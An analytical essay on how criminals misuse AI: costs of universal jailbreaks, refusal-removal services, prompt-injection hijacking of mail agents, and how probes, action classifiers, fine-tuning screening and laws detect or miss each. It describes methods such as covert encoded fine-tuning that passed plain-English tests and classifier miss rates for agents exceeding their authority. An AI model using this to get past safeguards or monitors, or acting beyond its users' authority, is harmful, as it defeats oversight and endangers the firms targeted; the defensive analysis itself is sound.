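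The estimated price follows from how a thrifty attacker would search. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half of them. The survivors go through about a hundred requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that proves reliable. Roughly,

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

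with a correction for candidates that are near copies of each other. The average came to about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal for Grok and 18 for Gemini, which accounts for most of the difference. Of the 500 that experts had chosen, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so a knowledgeable attacker would have to try only two or three.

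Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. From this bound, they estimate that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. In biology, the random search failed against all four models, including Grok and Gemini.

These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Adaptation made a big difference for Gray Swan's automated attacker in prompt injection, and the same may be true of jailbreaks. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, only whether they were specific and relevant.

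Some attackers may not need a jailbreak. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five AI models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism.

Abliteration.ai's AI safety removal service starts at $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). Mills also describes a test in May in which the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice took under ten minutes to remove the safeguards from two older open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3.

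| Route | Published price | What the attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $58 or $278, plus normal fees | Privacy, since the provider can watch and close the account |
| Jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | At least $14,200, if it is possible with known techniques | Privacy, and any certainty of success |
| Rent an altered model | From $20 a month | Some months of progress |
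| Alter a downloaded model | Minutes of work for smaller models | Some months of progress, and the cost of hardware |
| Hijack a victim's agent | As little as an email account | Choice of model and control over when the agent acts |

One jailbreak of Gemini costs more than renting an altered open-weight model for a year. The jailbreak is worth the extra money if the closed model is clearly better, but the strongest closed models were also the hardest to jailbreak. An attacker who can't get past their safeguards has to choose between a weaker closed model and an altered open-weight one, which may differ little in ability.

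Hijacking is hard to include in this comparison. Sending an email is free, but the Binance hackers spent months preparing. They also wanted access to the money, which a jailbroken or altered model does not provide.

### Crimes that nobody can see

Few confirmed cases involve altered models, although this reasoning suggests they should be popular with criminals. Reporting bias probably explains much of the gap. A provider can examine every request to its own models and has reason to publicise the accounts it has banned. A model on a criminal's own computer leaves no records for a provider to examine, and a rented model may leave few. Abliteration.ai, for example, advertises that it keeps no customer data by default.

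Suppose that criminals have committed $N$ crimes with private models, and that investigators have a chance $d$ of tracing each one to the model behind it. If the crimes are independent, the chance that nobody has reported any is

$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-d)^N$$

If investigators trace 1% of crimes committed with privately run models, there is about a 61% chance that 50 such crimes would produce no reports. It would take about 300 crimes for that chance to fall to 5%. If a provider recognises half the crimes on its own service, the chance of no reports would fall that low after only four or five. The true detection rates are unknown, but they almost certainly differ a great deal between the two kinds of misuse. The published cases are therefore reasonable evidence that account misuse is common, but they give little reason to think that private misuse is rare.

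Real hijackings are also underreported, but for a different reason. A hijacked agent uses permissions that its owner gave it, so a victim may notice missing money and never learn that an agent obeyed planted text. Companies may also prefer not to disclose a hijacking. Demonstrations are overrepresented because security companies win customers by publicising them.

There are few measurements even for terrorism, where governments have strong reason to want them. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center, notes that there appear to be no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to people who ask for help with a terrorist act.

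The bias should be weaker for catastrophes. Nobody would overlook an attack that killed hundreds of people, although investigators might take a long time to find out whether the attackers had used AI, and which model. No AI-assisted attack on that scale has come to light, and this is better evidence that none has happened than the lack of reports is for ordinary fraud.

### Predicting the first major attack

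*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack made possible by AI. "Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper explained some of the reasoning in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026).

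Casper predicts that the attackers will probably use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model. This fits the prices well, since both options are cheap. The prediction would be wrong if terrorists stole the weights of a well-protected model, trained one from scratch or got past the best safeguards. But it leaves open whether attackers will misuse accounts or alter models, which is the distinction that matters most to someone deciding whether to restrict open weights.

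The prediction also doesn't consider hijacking separately. That seems right for biological and chemical weapons, because terrorists would mainly need knowledge, which they can get without hijacking an agent. It is less convincing for cyberattacks. About two weeks after the Belfer Center published the paper, the Binance hackers used a hijacked tool to help steal more than six times the paper's threshold for damage. According to the FBI, this was theft by a state rather than terrorism, so the prediction still stands, but terrorists who wanted to cause a billion dollars in damage could try the same method.

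## Who can detect each threat and stop it

Defenders have more chances to notice a hijacking than to notice someone altering a model in private, but the signs are not always clear, and defenders cannot always respond effectively.

### Following a hijacking

In the theft of the merger mail, the chances to catch the hijacker come in this order:

| Step | Who could notice | Signal | Possible response |
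|---|---|---|---|
| The criminal tries out messages on their own agent | The AI provider | Repeated attempts that set off its filters | Ban the account |
| The message arrives | The firm's mail filter | Hidden or odd text | Quarantine the message |
| The agent reads it | An automated detector | Text that looks like a planted instruction | Warn the model or stop the task |
| The agent tries to forward the documents | A second detector, or an employee who has to approve | An unfamiliar recipient | Block the action |
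| The documents have gone | The firm's security staff | Logs of searches and outgoing mail | Revoke credentials, warn the people affected |

Providers can sometimes detect attackers while they practise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent months looking for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. By the end, developing one triggered many moderation flags. The testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans, but an ordinary customer would probably have been banned. A criminal who tests planted emails may trigger fewer flags because each email can look ordinary. Someone who is banned can also open another account unless the provider checks identities.

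The later steps of a hijacking are hard to spot because the agent uses its own login and usual machine to search and send mail, as it normally does. Only the purpose is wrong, and a list of actions doesn't show that. Logs are much more useful if they also record what the agent read just before it acted, because investigators can then find the text the attacker planted.

### Checking what an agent reads and does

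Auto mode, now the default in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, has checks at two points. Probes flag suspicious text in tool results, and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous.

The probes' effect varies greatly by model. Against the stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, a reduction of about 80%. On Claude Sonnet 5, which was the hardest of the tested models to hijack without probes, they cut it only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Perhaps only subtle attacks worked on Sonnet 5, and such attacks are also hard for a probe to recognise. When Shade attacked agents that operate a graphical interface, the probes did not change the success rate against Fable 5.1, which was already very low.

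Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, summarised by gu-log (2026), gives the classifier's error rates. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It works in two stages. The quick first stage alone would miss only 1.8% of the invented attempts but would wrongly flag 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage clears most of those false alarms but also lets through some attempts that the first stage flagged correctly.

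If the probes and the classifier made their mistakes independently, the classifier would miss 5.7% of the attacks that got past the probes, and Fable 5.1's rate of 12.80% with probes would fall to about 0.7%. The real figure could well be higher, because the two checks probably tend to miss the same attacks. For example, if a message asks the agent to send a document to a plausible supplier, both the message and the resulting email look ordinary, so the probes and the classifier could both miss the attack. Still, when Anthropic ran both checks in its browser tests, only one of 1,100 attempts on the older Fable 5 succeeded.

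An outside test had far worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on 253 actions by an agent in auto mode, in scenarios that varied in how much an action would affect and how risky the setting was. The classifier missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the rest. The test used an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and did not involve planted text. But a hijacked agent also exceeds its authority, so the 5.7% figure may not hold for a buyer's own agents.

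Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is a burden when hijackings are rare. If a share $\pi$ of actions comes from hijackings, and the classifier misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one action in 100,000 is hijacked, Anthropic's figures for data theft imply that about one alarm in 425 is real. That is tolerable if the software simply blocks the action, but not if a person has to investigate every alarm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a customer's team found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions, and takes this as evidence that the classifier works. It may work, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would produce the same figure in sessions of about 26 actions.

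Asking people to approve an AI's actions also has problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that people approve them unread. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, so nobody checks each action in those sessions.

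### After the alarm

An operator who discovers a hijacking can stop the agent, revoke its credentials and search the logs for other victims. These steps can prevent further theft, but they can't recover documents that have already left the firm.

The provider can also repair the service for everyone at once. In July 2025, CAISI's testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with a hijacking to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, and users did not have to install anything because the agent runs on OpenAI's machines. Making the model itself more resistant takes longer because it requires more training and a new release.

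All this monitoring reduces privacy. A probe has to read the firm's mail, and a log detailed enough to reconstruct a hijacking also contains the merger documents, which makes the log itself worth stealing. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new Anthropic system for business customers that tries to limit this loss by combining automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. The provider presumably cannot go back through old conversations when somebody discovers a new kind of attack, so the customer has to keep its own logs.

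### Following an attacker-built model

The owner of an altered model passes fewer people who might notice, and can avoid most of them:

| Step | Who could notice | Signal | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a closed model through a fine-tuning service | The provider | Training examples, the altered model's answers | Reject the job, delete the model |
| Altering an open-weight model on rented machines | The cloud company | The customer's identity, payment and choice of hardware | Refuse or close the account |
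| Sharing the result | The hosting site | Names, tags, complaints | Remove the file |
| Attacking | The target | Strange traffic, failed logins | Block the intruder, isolate machines |

A provider that sells fine-tuning can screen the training examples, test the altered model before the customer gets it, and monitor its use afterwards. Screening and testing can both miss an attack. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 to communicate in a code, with examples that each looked harmless. The model then complied with 99% of harmful requests written in the code, while tests in plain English showed nothing wrong. The provider therefore has to monitor use as well. Screening also means reading customers' data, which may be confidential, and it could easily flag a security company's malware collection as well as a criminal's. A criminal who is content with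 an open-weight model can avoid the service.

Hosting sites mostly see what uploaders tell them, which is why Hugging Face could identify a model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. Sites may also act too late. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. At that rate, a site that removed a model after a week would already have served about 700,000 copies, any of which people could pass on. Removing an altered version achieves even less if the original stays up, because someone else can repeat the alteration. Takedowns are still useful against casual offenders who would not know how to alter a model themselves.

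Cloud companies know who is paying and which machines each customer has rented, but normally not what the customer is computing. Checks on customers are therefore most promising against large training projects, which need a lot of hardware for a long time. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals and run the result needs much less. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fit in the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which businesses commonly rent. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need at least 35 such chips, and fewer customers order that many. Identity checks can discourage some criminals and help the police afterwards, but they don't stop anyone with their own hardware or a convincing false identity. Looking inside customers' machines would reveal more, but it would also expose the data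 of the many firms that run open-weight models to keep it private.

The target is the remaining defender, and it can often detect the attack without knowing whether a model or a person is behind it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so models' success there is poor evidence of how often they would go unnoticed in a well-guarded network. But a target that repels an attack protects only itself, and the attacker can use the same model against another firm.

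None of these defenders can recall a model once someone has downloaded a copy. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, it was able to restore the previous version because the model ran on its own servers. A downloaded model runs without any connection to its developer, and whoever downloaded it can delete any monitoring software that came with it.

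### Patching before open-weight models catch up

Defenders can, however, prepare for what those copies will do. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and AISI treats that gap as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to do this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it generally, and in June it invited about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The head start lasted a little under five months, until Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. That model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its refusals between 64%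 and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

For a flaw to be harmless by the time open-weight models catch up, four periods have to fit into the lag $L$:

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{patch}} + t_{\text{install}} < L$$

AI has greatly shortened the first period. The others still depend mostly on people, as the figures that Anthropic (2026) publishes for open-source software show. On November 2 they stood as follows:

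| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 went to them directly |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to the dashboard text quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Between the two dates, reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches. If maintainers worked at a steady pace, they had finished roughly 425 patches by the end of August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

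Review is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says people checked about 6,000 findings in six months. More than 28,000 others were still unreviewed and unreported in November. Checking them at that pace would take over two years, even if the models found nothing new.

The maintainers are often short of time. In a May update quoted by the link blog skybrian, Anthropic said that some had asked it to send reports more slowly and that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then were still unpatched, so the typical wait must be much longer.

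The count of 629 patches understates what Glasswing achieved, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and the count leaves out the partners' own software. *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, compared with about 25 in a normal one. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An internal issue may be much smaller than a flaw in widely used software, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a company with paid staff and full control of its code can act faster than a few volunteers.

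Critics think Anthropic has oversold the project. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. Anthropic rarely updates the ledger, which may explain part of the gap. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited just two. VulnCheck treats this as evidence against the danger, but the number would also be low if the programme got flaws patched before attackers learned of them.

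VulnCheck's point about false alarms is harder to answer. Anthropic's newer scanning service sends its findings straight to maintainers who sign up, without outside review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Skipping the review saves Anthropic time but gives maintainers more work.

Nobody seems to have published how quickly Glasswing's patches reached users. Anthropic warns that a patch may not be widely installed. Firefox updates itself, but a hospital's equipment may run old software for years, and a published patch can help attackers work out what the flaw was. People who find flaws therefore usually keep the technical details private for a while after a patch appears.

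According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 the company will share full details of a flaw 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Maintainers will get 30 days instead of 90 to deal with a serious flaw before Anthropic makes it public, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic argues that other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time. This is plausible, but some serious reports have already passed the 90-day deadline, and a shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more working hours. Funding might, and TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic is putting $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, including patching.

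### Does monitoring push attackers towards private models?

When providers monitor their customers closely, criminals have a reason to move to models that nobody monitors. There seems to be no good evidence yet of how many have moved for this reason. Measuring this would require following attackers after a provider bans them, or comparing which models they choose before and after a provider tightens its checks.

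The indirect evidence is weak on both sides. Providers keep catching criminals and state-backed groups on their own services, so many attackers still use those services. Blanco reports Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. But investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, so the lack of a public attribution is little evidence that no such attack happened.

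Attackers might also switch from closed to open models in future to save money, even if no provider monitored them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

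Monitoring closed models can still reduce successful attacks when it drives attackers to private models, as long as the private models are weaker. Suppose 100 attackers would use a closed model and 20 of them would succeed. If monitoring drives all 100 to private models that work half as often, 10 succeed. This benefit disappears once private models are equally good. Even before then, no provider can warn the victims or learn from the requests of attackers who have switched.

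However, the objection applies much less to monitoring agents for hijacking than to monitoring customers. A hijacker wants the victim's access, which a private model doesn't supply. If probes and approval rules protect the firm's mail agent, the criminal can still use a private model to attack the mail server, but then has to find a flaw the firm hasn't patched.

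## Which laws and policies reach each threat

Stealing the merger mail is a crime whether the thief hijacks an AI agent or uses an altered model. In the United States, the main computer crime statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, prohibits unauthorised access to a computer by either method. President Trump made such cases a priority for federal prosecutors in an executive order of June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers anyone who uses AI to break into a computer and specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. Prosecutors still have to identify the criminal, and they can rarely arrest the staff of a foreign intelligence service.

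Most other AI policy tries to reach attackers indirectly, by regulating the companies whose models, chips or services they might use. These are the main measures as they stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status | What it mainly reaches | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Their developers | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Weight theft, serious incidents | Anyone who alters a model cheaply |
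| California's frontier AI law | Developers of very large models | In effect since January 2026 | Weight theft, catastrophes | Smaller developers, people who only alter models |
| CAISI's guidance on agents | Nobody | Voluntary | Hijacking | Any company that ignores it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers and substantial modifiers of commercial software | Covers products sold after December 9, 2026 | Harm to consumers from hijacked agents | Non-commercial software, business losses |
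| US rule on remote access to chips | Data centres and chip exporters | In force since November 19, 2026 | Large-scale training | Anyone who needs little computing |
| China's export controls on AI | Chinese exporters | Draft | New technology leaving China | Users of technology that is already public |
| US testing before release | Developers who volunteer | Operating, but unpublished | New closed models | Open-weight models, reportedly |
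| US export-control order to one company | The company that receives it | Used and lifted in June 2026 | Hosted models | Anyone with their own copy |

### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must send a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if it involves a serious security breach, such as theft of the model's weights.

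The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download, and it ends when a developer publishes the weights of its own model. The first exemption is reasonable, because nobody needs to steal a model if a better one is free, but it makes one company's duties depend on what other companies release. If open-weight models stayed three months behind closed ones in every respect, developers could stop applying the commitment to a closed model a few months after launching it.

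These duties fit weight theft much better than hijacking. If an attacker stole one firm's mail through its own agent, that would probably not count as a serious incident. Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to a rule against hijacking. It requires "high-risk" systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or outputs. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, so the article would cover an agent that controls a water supply but not an ordinary email assistant. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements to as late as December 2027.

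California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

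The law counts weight theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. It also covers catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was well above the damage threshold but might not qualify. For cyberattacks and thefts, the definition also requires that the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and the hackers, who prepared for months, probably directed the AI tool they had hijacked.

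Few places have gone even this far. Bengio and colleagues found in February that most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. New York has also passed frontier-model legislation. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that members of both US parties had circulated a draft federal law that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

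### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

CAISI publishes voluntary advice on testing agents for hijacking. Its tests suggest that a binding standard would be hard to write. The strongest attack already in use hijacked the test agent 11% of the time. When testers from CAISI and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for that model, the rate rose to 81%. The testers developed these attacks in a simulated office, but they also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging. An agent could therefore pass a fixed test and still be easy to hijack. A useful standard would have to require new attacks for each model, which would cost more and make it harder to define a pass.

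Liability law avoids this difficulty because it applies after someone has been harmed and determines who should pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defective AI system does not have to prove that its maker was careless. The maker remains liable even if a third party, such as a hijacker, contributed to the damage. A company that failed to make its agent resist a well-known injection, when it could have done so, would have a weak defense.

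However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data, so the firm whose merger mail was stolen could not use it. The firm would have to sue its supplier under their contract, or under ordinary negligence law if that applies, and the contract may well limit what the supplier owes. If the stolen mail included customers' data, the firm might itself be sued.

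### Thresholds and altered models

A computing threshold is a practical way to identify companies that train large models, because developers can measure how much computing they use and few companies use enough to reach the threshold. It works badly for identifying people who alter somebody else's model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification is significant. As a rough test, the guidelines ask whether it used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model trains on. For a modification that keeps the model the same size,

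$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{6ND_{\text{modification}}}{6ND_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose an attacker trains a model three times on 9,000 harmful requests with answers, at about 500 tokens per pair, for a total of 13.5 million tokens. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the attack took about one millionth as much computing. The attacker would have to repeat it some 370,000 times to reach a third of the original computing. Refusal removal falls even further below that threshold because it involves no training. An attacker with a budget of several million dollars, like the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, would probably stay below it too.

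Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot because the modifications that matter most are too small to meet the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help much. If it were low enough to cover attackers, it would also cover hobbyists who teach a model to write in their own style, and the hobbyists would be more likely to comply. The Act also mostly regulates what is put on the market, and a criminal who keeps an altered model private has not put it on the market.

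The Product Liability Directive looks more promising as a way to reach companies that sell altered models, because anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The directive sets no computing threshold for this. But a claimant would have to show that the model was defective, and the seller would reply that it did what the customer wanted. A court might still find that the public is entitled to expect a safer model. The directive exempts people who share altered models for free, outside any business.

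### Chips and borders

American chip controls target the training of harmful models from scratch, which is the most expensive way to get one. Until recently, companies that could not import advanced chips could rent them in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to prevent this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping the chips.

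Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a data centre now needs a licence for the chips it uses to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass them on. Many US-owned customers in those five countries are exempt.

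The word "significant" excludes nearly every attacker who alters an existing model, since one rented server may be enough to do it. A criminal can also own the hardware or rent it through a front company. Gomes mentions a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months before American authorities broke it up.

The rule could still affect attackers indirectly. The best downloadable models come from Chinese companies, and if those companies train more slowly, criminals everywhere will wait longer for a better model to alter, and the many legitimate users of those models will also wait longer for improvements. The rule doesn't affect weights that are already public.

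China is considering export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported in October on draft rules for 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The rules would apply to deploying a restricted model abroad, but not to foreigners using one through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If Beijing adopts the draft and applies the licensing to model weights, it could block a dangerous release in advance. The commerce ministry names preventing misuse as one of its aims, but the exemption would let attackers keep using everything Chinese companies have published so far.

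### Testing models before release

The June executive order also set up a system for testing powerful models before release in the United States. The National Security Agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

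The order does not mention open-weight models. Their exemption comes from the framework that officials wrote to carry it out, and the public knows about it only from unnamed sources. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, said that the framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open-weight models from American companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an open-weight model might still face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

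Outsiders cannot check any of this against the framework itself. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that this had not changed in September. Around the beginning of November, the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says that one of the things still unknown is which models the framework covers.

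If the reports are right, the exemption is odd, because testing before release matters most for open weights, which the developer cannot recall. A review after a sharp improvement would come too late for the version that improved. Perhaps officials thought that open-weight models were too far behind to matter, or that testing them would disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones.

The system also would not cover a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but average at hacking, because the test measures only hacking. The order does not address how easily outsiders can hijack a model. Another section should help against both threats by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Project Glasswing found that most of the backlog is in patching.

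### How the government switched off two models

Ten days after signing an order that disclaims licensing, the administration used export law to restrict two models that were already in use. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

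The government and the company disagreed about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to jailbreak Fable 5 into helping with a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. It argued that applying such a standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

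The legal basis was uncertain as well. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But the technology itself must be released, and a Fable user sees only an answer, not the weights or source code.

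Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. A lawsuit filed on June 23, apparently by one of Anthropic's customers, also argued that existing law did not clearly cover remote access. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on the question. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June 30 announcement that it would start restoring access the next day.

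### Why nobody can do this to a downloaded model

The order worked quickly because Anthropic controlled every copy of the models that customers used. The government needed to write to only one company, which was in the United States and had a great deal to lose by refusing. Customers had no say, and everyone lost access to Fable 5, including attackers who had jailbroken it or hijacked an agent that ran on it.

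An open-weight model has as many off switches as it has owners. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, a government orders them all to delete it, and each independently obeys with probability $c$. Then

$$P(\text{no copies left}) = c^{1000}$$

If 99% obey, about ten copies survive on average, and the chance that none does is roughly 0.004%. Any surviving copy can be duplicated. The 1% who keep their copies are also unlikely to be a random group, since people planning a crime have the strongest reason to disobey.

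A further obstacle is that American export law generally excludes software that its maker has published for anyone to obtain. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, even Anthropic might have been able to use this exception, though it hosted its models. The exception fits freely downloadable weights much better. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but it also excluded published ones, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay with nearly the same title as Gomes's paper, compares such controls to guarding a factory "while the blueprints are posted online".

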